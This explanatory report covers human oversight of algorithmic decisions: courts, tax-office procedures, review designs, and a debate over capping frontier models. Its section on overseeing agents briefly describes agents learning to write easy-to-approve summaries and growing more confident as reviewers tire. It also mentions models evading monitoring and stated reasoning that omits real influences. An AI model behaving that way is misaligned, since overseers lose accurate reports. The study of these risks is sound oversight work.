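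The EU AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include some used in policing, education and employment, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect six days before that date postponed them to December 2, 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. For AI built into products such as machinery, the date is now August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. There is therefore no record yet of how regulators or courts will enforce Article 14.

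American states are adding similar duties. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among those strengthening their rules through measures such as inventories of systems, impact assessments and human review. He worries that legislators will confuse a human's presence with human judgement. In his research, people came to rely more on AI that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at spotting even obvious errors. If the same happens to reviewers, someone who meets the legal standard at first may no longer meet it a year later.

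### Rules for judges

In the 2016 Loomis case, Wisconsin's supreme court ruled that judges may consider a defendant's risk score at sentencing, as long as they retain discretion and the score doesn't determine the sentence. Eric Loomis had challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge considered his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept the formula secret. The court also required COMPAS scores to come with written warnings, including that studies had raised questions about whether the tool overrates the risk of minority defendants.

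The warnings are true but hard to use. A judge who reads that a score of eight may be too high for some defendants doesn't learn whether it is too high for the man in front of her, or by how much. The warning has no effect unless she adjusts for it, and because she has to guess at the adjustment, she may make the estimate worse.

Green also thinks the court's reasoning is circular. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to have one that may never change a sentence. This criticism is a little unfair to the court, which was explaining why the score had done no harm in one case. Suppose the other facts would support anything from four to six years, and the judge chooses six because of the score. The score has influenced the sentence without being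 its only basis, which the court seems to permit. In practice, though, an appeal court can't easily tell this judge from one who started with the score and found supporting facts afterwards.

A court can avoid that difficulty by keeping AI out of the decision. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, issued a policy for the state's lower courts that lets judges and staff use approved AI tools for some supporting tasks, but not to reach a finding or decide a case. They must check the results and record each use, which gives an auditor some evidence. The rule is clear, but AI may still influence a finding written entirely by the judge, for example if an AI summary of the evidence leaves out a witness.

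### Twelve false assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how the EU's own institutions use personal data, has criticised the belief that adding a person makes a system safe. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), one of its briefings on technology, lists twelve mistaken assumptions:

- **About the system:** it will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and it will hand unusual cases to a person.
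- **About people working with it:** automation doesn't influence their judgement; a decision isn't automated if someone supervises it; the supervisor has the authority to decide; people and machines do better together; the supervisor has a practical way to override the system; explanations improve oversight; and oversight can make up for a poor system.
- **About the supervisors themselves:** they know what to do, they are able to do it, and they have the right intentions.

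From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted Poland's job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Employment advisers had the formal power to change its choice, but this power meant little in practice because they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers also discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

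The British exam regulator made a different mistake in 2020, when it used an algorithm to standardise school grades during the pandemic. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had access to people with the skill to find the problem, but kept them away from the decision. Its external advisory group couldn't change how the algorithm was applied, and when the Royal Statistical Society offered help, the regulator asked for non-disclosure agreements.

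The briefing also gives two reasons why a right to an explanation may not help reviewers. In an experiment, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation. An explanation of how a system handles ordinary cases also may not show reviewers that the system can't handle the present one.

These examples show that each assumption can be false, but not how often it is. Some also come from settings very different from a court or ministry. The briefing discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots had to overcome a faulty automatic system in an emergency, whereas a regulator can usually take a month. But the briefing's practical advice applies more widely. It says that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, an organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself.

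It also adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a means of intervening, access to relevant information, the power to override, and intentions that fit the role. The last condition is close to the incentive that the AI Act largely leaves out, but intentions and incentives can conflict, since a reviewer with good intentions can still be fired for working slowly.

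### Making the agency prove its case first

If reviewers can't be relied on to catch a system's errors, the errors should be found before an agency adopts it. Green would require the agency to publish a written justification and wait for the public or an elected body to approve the system.

The justification must address two questions. The first is whether the algorithm should be used for the decision at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by rigorous tests and by how open its design is to inspection.

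| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide without the algorithm |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mainly or alone | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

The second question is whether people using the algorithm decide better than they would without it. The agency would have to run experiments, first with laypeople and then with the officials who would use the algorithm, and keep monitoring those officials afterwards. At the time of Green's survey, no policy required such a test before an algorithm was adopted. This is the most useful part of the proposal because it requires evidence about the reviewers as well as the software.

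One objection to the default is that, if the evidence is inconclusive, people go on deciding as before without having to show that they decide well. Flint got worse results by going back to having people choose which pipes to dig up, and Coglianese's right to a better decision would subject the human process to the same test as the system. Approval may also go out of date quickly. A council could spend a year reviewing a system that the vendor replaces every few months, so the agency would need to repeat at least the basic tests after each major change.

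Green suggests adapting existing procedures to obtain public approval. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have had to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. American federal agencies already have to publish most proposed regulations, invite comments and respond to the important ones. If an agency ignores a serious objection to its model, the people who raised it can go to court.

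### How courts review an agency's model

Courts that review a regulator's forecast are in much the same position as inspectors who review software that predicts better than they do. The judges usually know less about the subject than the agency does, but they have the power to reject its conclusion.

The leading American case on expert predictions is Baltimore Gas, which the Supreme Court decided in 1983. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment. Nobody could be sure of that, since the waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years. The court unanimously upheld the assumption. It said a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

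The court still had reasons to accept the assumption. The commission had openly acknowledged the uncertainty and had made other assumptions in the same calculation that probably overstated the harm. The judges could check both points without knowing how rock and groundwater would behave.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, describes this as using procedure to make up for missing knowledge. Under "hard look" review, American courts ask whether an agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons for a decision, not a justification it invented later. In another case from 1983, the Supreme Court rejected an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency doubted that the belts would do much good, since drivers could detach them, but it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The judges could see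 that gap without estimating how many lives airbags would save.

Lower courts have applied the same approach to models. An agency has to explain a model's assumptions and methods, and defend them if challenged. Its use of the model is arbitrary if the model has no rational relationship to what it is supposed to represent. In 1994 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's use of a general model of how pollutants spread through the air, because the agency hadn't justified applying it to an industrial chemical that is solid at room temperature. In 2007 the same court struck down part of a rule that let truckers drive eleven hours a day instead of ten, because the agency behind the rule had relied on a model of crash risk without letting the public comment on the model's method.

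Neither ruling required the judges to build a better model. The test is therefore weak, and a wrong model can pass it. A court that demanded more would often replace an expert's forecast with a worse one of its own.

### What Loper Bright changed

In Loper Bright (2024), the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, a forty-year-old doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Courts now have to decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still find that Congress left some choices to the agency. The ruling did not end deference to agencies' findings of fact or predictions. In 2025 the Court cited Baltimore Gas again when it upheld the environmental review of a proposed railway in Utah.

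Suppose a law lets an agency restrict any chemical that poses a significant risk to health. If a company argues that "health" doesn't cover mild headaches, the court decides for itself what the word means. If the company disputes the agency's forecast of 40 deaths a year, the court will defer to the agency unless the forecast is badly reasoned.

The two questions can be hard to separate when an agency uses one model to answer both. If the agency's software counts only deaths, the agency has in effect decided that illness isn't a significant risk. That is an interpretation of the law, even if an engineer made it while choosing what the software should predict. After Loper Bright, the agency has less claim to deference on such a choice, but people challenging the rule first have to discover that the choice was made.

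### If the forecast comes from an opaque AI system

Suppose a large AI model produced the figure of 40 deaths, and nobody at the agency can explain how. A court that presumed the model reliable, as English criminal courts presume computers to be, would not be reviewing it. But rejecting every forecast that lacks a full explanation would go too far, because that would also exclude forecasts from DeepMind's hurricane model.

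The agency could honestly give the system's track record as its reason, as the forecaster did for Hurricane Isaias. A court can examine that reason quite well by asking how many similar forecasts the system has made, who scored them, and whether it did better than simpler methods. The agency will often have no such record for predicting the effects of a new regulation, and a court should notice if the agency cites the system's success at predicting elections instead.

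The agency might instead ask the system to explain the forecast, then publish the explanation. Caputo suggests that by inspecting models and monitoring their written reasoning, courts could eventually learn more about a model's reasons than they can about a human agency's motives. That is possible, but a model's stated reasoning can omit things that affected its answer. For now, such an explanation is useful mainly as a list of claims that other people can check.

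Courts should be particularly careful about confident forecasts. Suppose the system has forecast 40 past events at 95% probability, and eight of them didn't happen. A calibrated system would have been wrong about two of them. If the forecasts were independent, its chance of being wrong about eight or more would be less than one in a thousand. The system may still be the best available, but the agency should treat its 95% as closer to 80%. A rule that makes sense only at 95% would then need another justification.

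An agency can also make an unreliable forecast look solid by choosing among several. Extra forecasts are easy to produce, and the same system can give different answers when someone repeats or rephrases the question. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of supporting the rule the minister wants, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will support it. The published forecast will look the same whether it was the first attempt or the tenth. A court can deal with this by requiring the agency to keep every question it asked and every answer it received.

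The ruling on truckers' hours suggests that the public record should also show which version of the system the agency used and what information it received, because people need both to challenge the forecast. Ideally, they could also test that version with their own questions, for example to see whether the forecast changes when they correct a mistaken figure. Testing the system repeatedly is easier than repeatedly questioning a human expert, but only if the vendor still runs the old version when the case reaches court two years later.

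## Procedures meant to preserve independent judgement, and how they have fared in tests

A court can ask an agency how it made a forecast, but someone at the agency still has to notice when a forecast is wrong. Whether anyone notices may depend on how the agency organizes the work.

The easiest change is to have the inspector write down her verdict on a return before she sees the software's. This protects her from *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to an answer seen before forming one's own view. It also leaves a record of her unaided judgement.

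In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record their own answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step didn't make them slower. Writing down an answer first seems to make people stick to it, but not to make them better at judging when they should.

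*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten sets of experimental data. In several of them, people judged each case before they saw the AI's answer. When the AI contradicted them, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much. Anthropic's analysts switched 60% of the time when their agent contradicted them, so people may abandon a recorded judgement more often when the system can argue.

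### Combining separate judgements by rule

If people handle advice badly, an office could stop giving it to them. Berger and colleagues propose a *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure using more than 41,000 existing judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with those of every possible pair of people who had judged it unaided, and counted how often the procedure would have reached the right answer. They compared this with the results of people who had received the AI's advice in the usual way.

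The tree did better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. Weak performers gained about 8 points and strong ones about 2. In 16 further comparisons where the AI also explained its advice, the tree did better in 11 and worse in three. All three were on a task where people had to spot fake hotel reviews and were right only 51% of the time, so the human tiebreaker was close to guessing and didn't help.

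The gain comes from cases in which the AI and the first person disagreed. In every hundred cases, the AI contradicted the first person correctly in about 21 and incorrectly in 13. People who got advice ended up right in about 7 of the 21 and 10 of the 13, a total of 17 or 18. Tiebreakers were right in about 15 of the 21 and 6 of the 13, a total of 21. An office that simply took the AI's answer in every disagreement would also have been right in 21. On these averages, the tree keeps people from rejecting good advice but does little to catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice.

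The tax office can calculate the tree's accuracy in advance. If the software is right 90% of the time, inspectors are right 75% of the time and their errors are all independent, the tree is right on exactly 90% of returns, the same as the software alone. This is because two inspectors who both contradict the software have combined odds of 3 × 3 to 1, which equal its 9 to 1. If the software improves to 99%, the tree is right on only 93% of returns, and the office would do better using the software alone.

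The office would also need a second inspector for 30% of returns (22% to 49% across the ten datasets). In return, it would have a first inspector who still judges every return unaided, and a record of how her errors relate to the software's. That may be worth more than a point or two of accuracy. But in a real office, the second inspector would know that the first had disagreed with the software, and might well guess which judgement was whose. The data come from people who judged alone, so they can't show how that knowledge would affect her decision.

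### Withholding the output when the system is unsure

An office can also show the software's verdict on only some returns. Bhatt and Sargeant (2024), in *When Should Algorithms Resign?*, call this *algorithmic resignation*. They propose that an organisation hide the output when the prediction is very uncertain, when the case is unlike the system's training data, or when a particular user is better off without it. Softer versions show the output with a warning or make it harder to reach. The paper does not test the proposal.

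Hiding the software's verdict on cases where its confidence is low improves accuracy only if people do better on those cases than the software does. Suppose the software is right on 95% of the four in five tax returns where its confidence is high and on 70% of the rest, or 90% overall. If the inspector decides the low-confidence returns without seeing its verdict and gets 75% of them right, the office's accuracy rises to 91%. If she gets only 65% right, it falls to 89%. The office also needs software whose confidence indicates how likely it is to be right, and on the deception questions that Xu and colleagues used, the AI's confidence was no guide at all.

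In 2025, Nora Eisemann and colleagues reported on a similar procedure in German breast cancer screening, covering about 463,000 women at 12 sites. The software labelled a scan as normal when its confidence was high, and displayed nothing on less certain scans. If it rated a scan as highly suspicious, its warning appeared only after a radiologist had recorded the scan as normal. Radiologists who used the software found 6.7 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.7 for those who didn't, and they didn't call back more women for further tests. The delayed warnings led to 204 diagnoses.

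The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Still, the evidence comes from a working institution, and the software never recommended dismissing a possible cancer when its prediction was uncertain. A court would have more trouble copying the procedure because it has no equivalent of a biopsy, which soon shows whether a warning was right.

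### Making people stop and think

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest interrupting reviewers at important moments with questions such as what evidence would change their minds. Anjali Singh, Zhitong Guan and Soo Young Rieh had earlier tried similar prompts on 40 university students searching for information with an AI tool. The students explored more topics and asked more follow-up questions, but the study didn't test whether people reject wrong answers more often.

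In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested whether delays and obstacles would make people less likely to follow an AI's wrong suggestions. They had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to click to see it. Taken together, these designs made people follow wrong suggestions less often than they did when the suggestions just came with explanations. The designs helped most among people who enjoy thinking hard, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

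I would expect any such effect to fade in an office, though that is a guess.

An inspector who sees a question sixty times a day soon answers it without thinking. The question may also encourage her to look for exceptional circumstances that justify overruling the system, and she already finds too many.

### Planting errors

An office can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by planting some. It fills part of the inspector's queue with returns whose verdicts it knows are wrong, then counts how many she corrects. The office already knows the right answers, so it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors *canaries*, and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

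For years, airport software has added fake images of guns and bombs to X-rays of real luggage and told screeners afterwards which ones were fake. Planting these images may improve screeners' attention as well as measure it, because people overlook things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers who searched cluttered pictures for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. People who review the output of very accurate software are also looking for something rare, since the software seldom makes an error.

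The software fault in Allegheny County was an accidental version of the same test, and the hotline staff did fairly well. A deliberate test could provide the evidence about reviewers that Green wants agencies to publish before adopting a system.

Every planted return takes up an inspector's time, and somebody must remove it before a real taxpayer gets a letter. An inspector who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so the office needs many planted errors to judge one person. The office can also plant only the kinds of error it has already thought of, so staff could become very good at spotting those and still miss a new kind.

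### Auditing the overrides

Suppose the tax office investigates 200 overrides and finds that 90 (45%) were right and 110 were wrong. Each right override corrected a mistake by the software and each wrong one introduced a mistake, so the office made 20 fewer correct decisions than if it had followed the software every time.

That doesn't prove that the reviewers do harm. Chance could move the figure by seven points either way, so the true rate might be slightly above half. Right and wrong overrides may also differ in importance. If a right override does more than 1.22 times as much good as a wrong one does harm, the office is better off with all 200 overrides than with none.

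The average can also hide good reviewers. Suppose 20 inspectors each made ten overrides. Four of them are skilled at it and are right 60% of the time, which gives 24 right and 16 wrong. The other sixteen account for 66 right and 94 wrong. Banning all overrides would give the office 20 more correct decisions, but letting only the four skilled inspectors continue would give it 28 more.

The talented inspectors are hard to identify. If the office gives wider discretion to everyone who got at least seven out of ten right, it should expect to pick only one or two of the four, plus one of the others who was lucky. At ten overrides a year, an inspector who is right 60% of the time would need about a decade to build a record clearly better than chance. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, about 10% of judges beat the algorithm, but some 600 cases per judge were too few to tell which ones.

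Sorting the overrides by the inspectors' reasons may work better, because it pools all the inspectors' cases. Suppose that in 60 of the 200 overrides the inspector had a document that the software lacked, and 42 of those (70%) were right. In the other 140 she had only reread the return, and 48 (34%) were right. That difference is far too large to be luck. The office could then allow overrides based on new documents and require a second opinion for the rest, without having to decide who its best inspectors are.

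An audit should also cover a random sample of returns on which nobody overrode the software, or it will miss every error the staff let through. The Weather Prediction Center's scoring of its forecasters' changes comes closest to such an audit, but the center also gave the forecasters a better starting forecast, so their improvement can't be attributed to the scoring alone.

### Practice without the system

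In a 1996 experiment cited by Mitchell and colleagues, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested whether regularly doing a task by hand helps people notice when an automated system fails at it. People in a flight simulator did two other tasks manually while watching an automated system that monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes, they missed most of its failures. Some of them then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes before handing the job back to the system. Afterwards, they caught significantly more failures than people who had only watched.

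It is encouraging that the period was only ten minutes, but it probably restored attention more than skill. Airlines also worry about skill, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged them to let pilots fly by hand more often. Flying by hand on a clear day reduces safety very little.

A tax office would give up more. If inspectors decide a tenth of all returns unaided, at 75% accuracy instead of 90%, the office's overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points. It can avoid most of that loss by also running the software on those returns and comparing the answers before it sends any letters. The procedure then mainly takes up inspectors' time, and it gives the office a regular measurement of how accurate they still are on their own.

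### A second system

An office that can't use people to check its software might use a second system. Suppose each system is right on 90% of returns. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of returns and are right on nearly 99% of those, so the inspector can concentrate on the other 18%. But if the second system catches only 30% of the first one's errors, they agree on 94% of returns and are right on under 93% of those, which is only slightly better than the 90% from one system alone.

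Systems built separately can still make the same errors. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but several would fail on the same input far more often than expected by chance, presumably because the same parts of the problem were hard for all the programmers. Language models also share errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

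The best second source is one that works from different evidence, like the radar stations that showed no missiles during the 1979 false alarm. An office that can only buy a second model should first run both models on old cases with known answers and count the errors they share.

### Overseeing AI agents

Most of these procedures assume one output per case, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps, such as searching files, running code and sending messages, and ask for approval along the way. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising this weakens the abilities that supervision requires. People approve so many requests that they stop reading them. If developers then train the next agent to treat those approvals as signs of success, it may learn to write summaries that are easy to approve.

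Their paper is an argument with a list of remedies, and they run no trials of their own. Besides canaries, reflective questions and practice without AI, they would limit what an agent can do without permission, and present related actions together so that a reviewer can judge them as a whole. They would use breaks, shifts and rotation against fatigue. Most of this comes from earlier research on automation, much of it about other kinds of system. Two ideas are new and untested:

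- tracking whether a reviewer still asks for more information when the stakes rise;
- checking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the agent. Neither measure is very informative alone. Fewer disagreements could mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully or that the agent has improved, and planting errors would help distinguish the two. They concede that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers will adjust their behaviour to satisfy the measure once they know about it. For example, a reviewer who is being timed can leave the page open without reading it.

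The proposals about jobs may matter most for public bodies. They are that nobody should give an approval they benefit from, and that productivity targets shouldn't punish careful checking. Robodebt broke the first rule, and an on-screen reminder would not have made up for that.

### Limiting the gap itself

These procedures all try to help people keep up with a system, but OpenAI has also suggested limiting the systems themselves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human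 abilities grow, but that the company named no first limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the essay as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

The suggested measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. At each word, the model assigns a probability p to the word that comes next. The average of −ln p is the model's *loss*, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that always gave the right word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity. (Models predict fragments of words, but the idea is the same.) Developers measure perplexity after *pretraining*, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and before *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts tasks and learns from feedback.

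Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports his examples, which use Anthropic's internal capability score. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

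Kaplan also objects that companies could respond by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Or they could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. He would also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

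OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed the measure, had conceded that it leaves out advances made after pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that developers could game it. They still think a limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing down. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would give at least as much weight to AI's share of the work of building models and to whether people are getting better at monitoring AI.

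For a court or a tax office, the relevant gap is the difference in accuracy between the system and its officials on their own task. Limiting the most advanced models might not affect that gap at all. The bail score that beat most judges, for example, was calculated by adding up a few point values. The gap can also widen without any progress in AI if the officials become less skilled.

A slower pace could still help institutions learn from their overrides. Collecting enough of them takes years, and a vendor that replaces its system every few months makes much of that record obsolete before anyone can use it.
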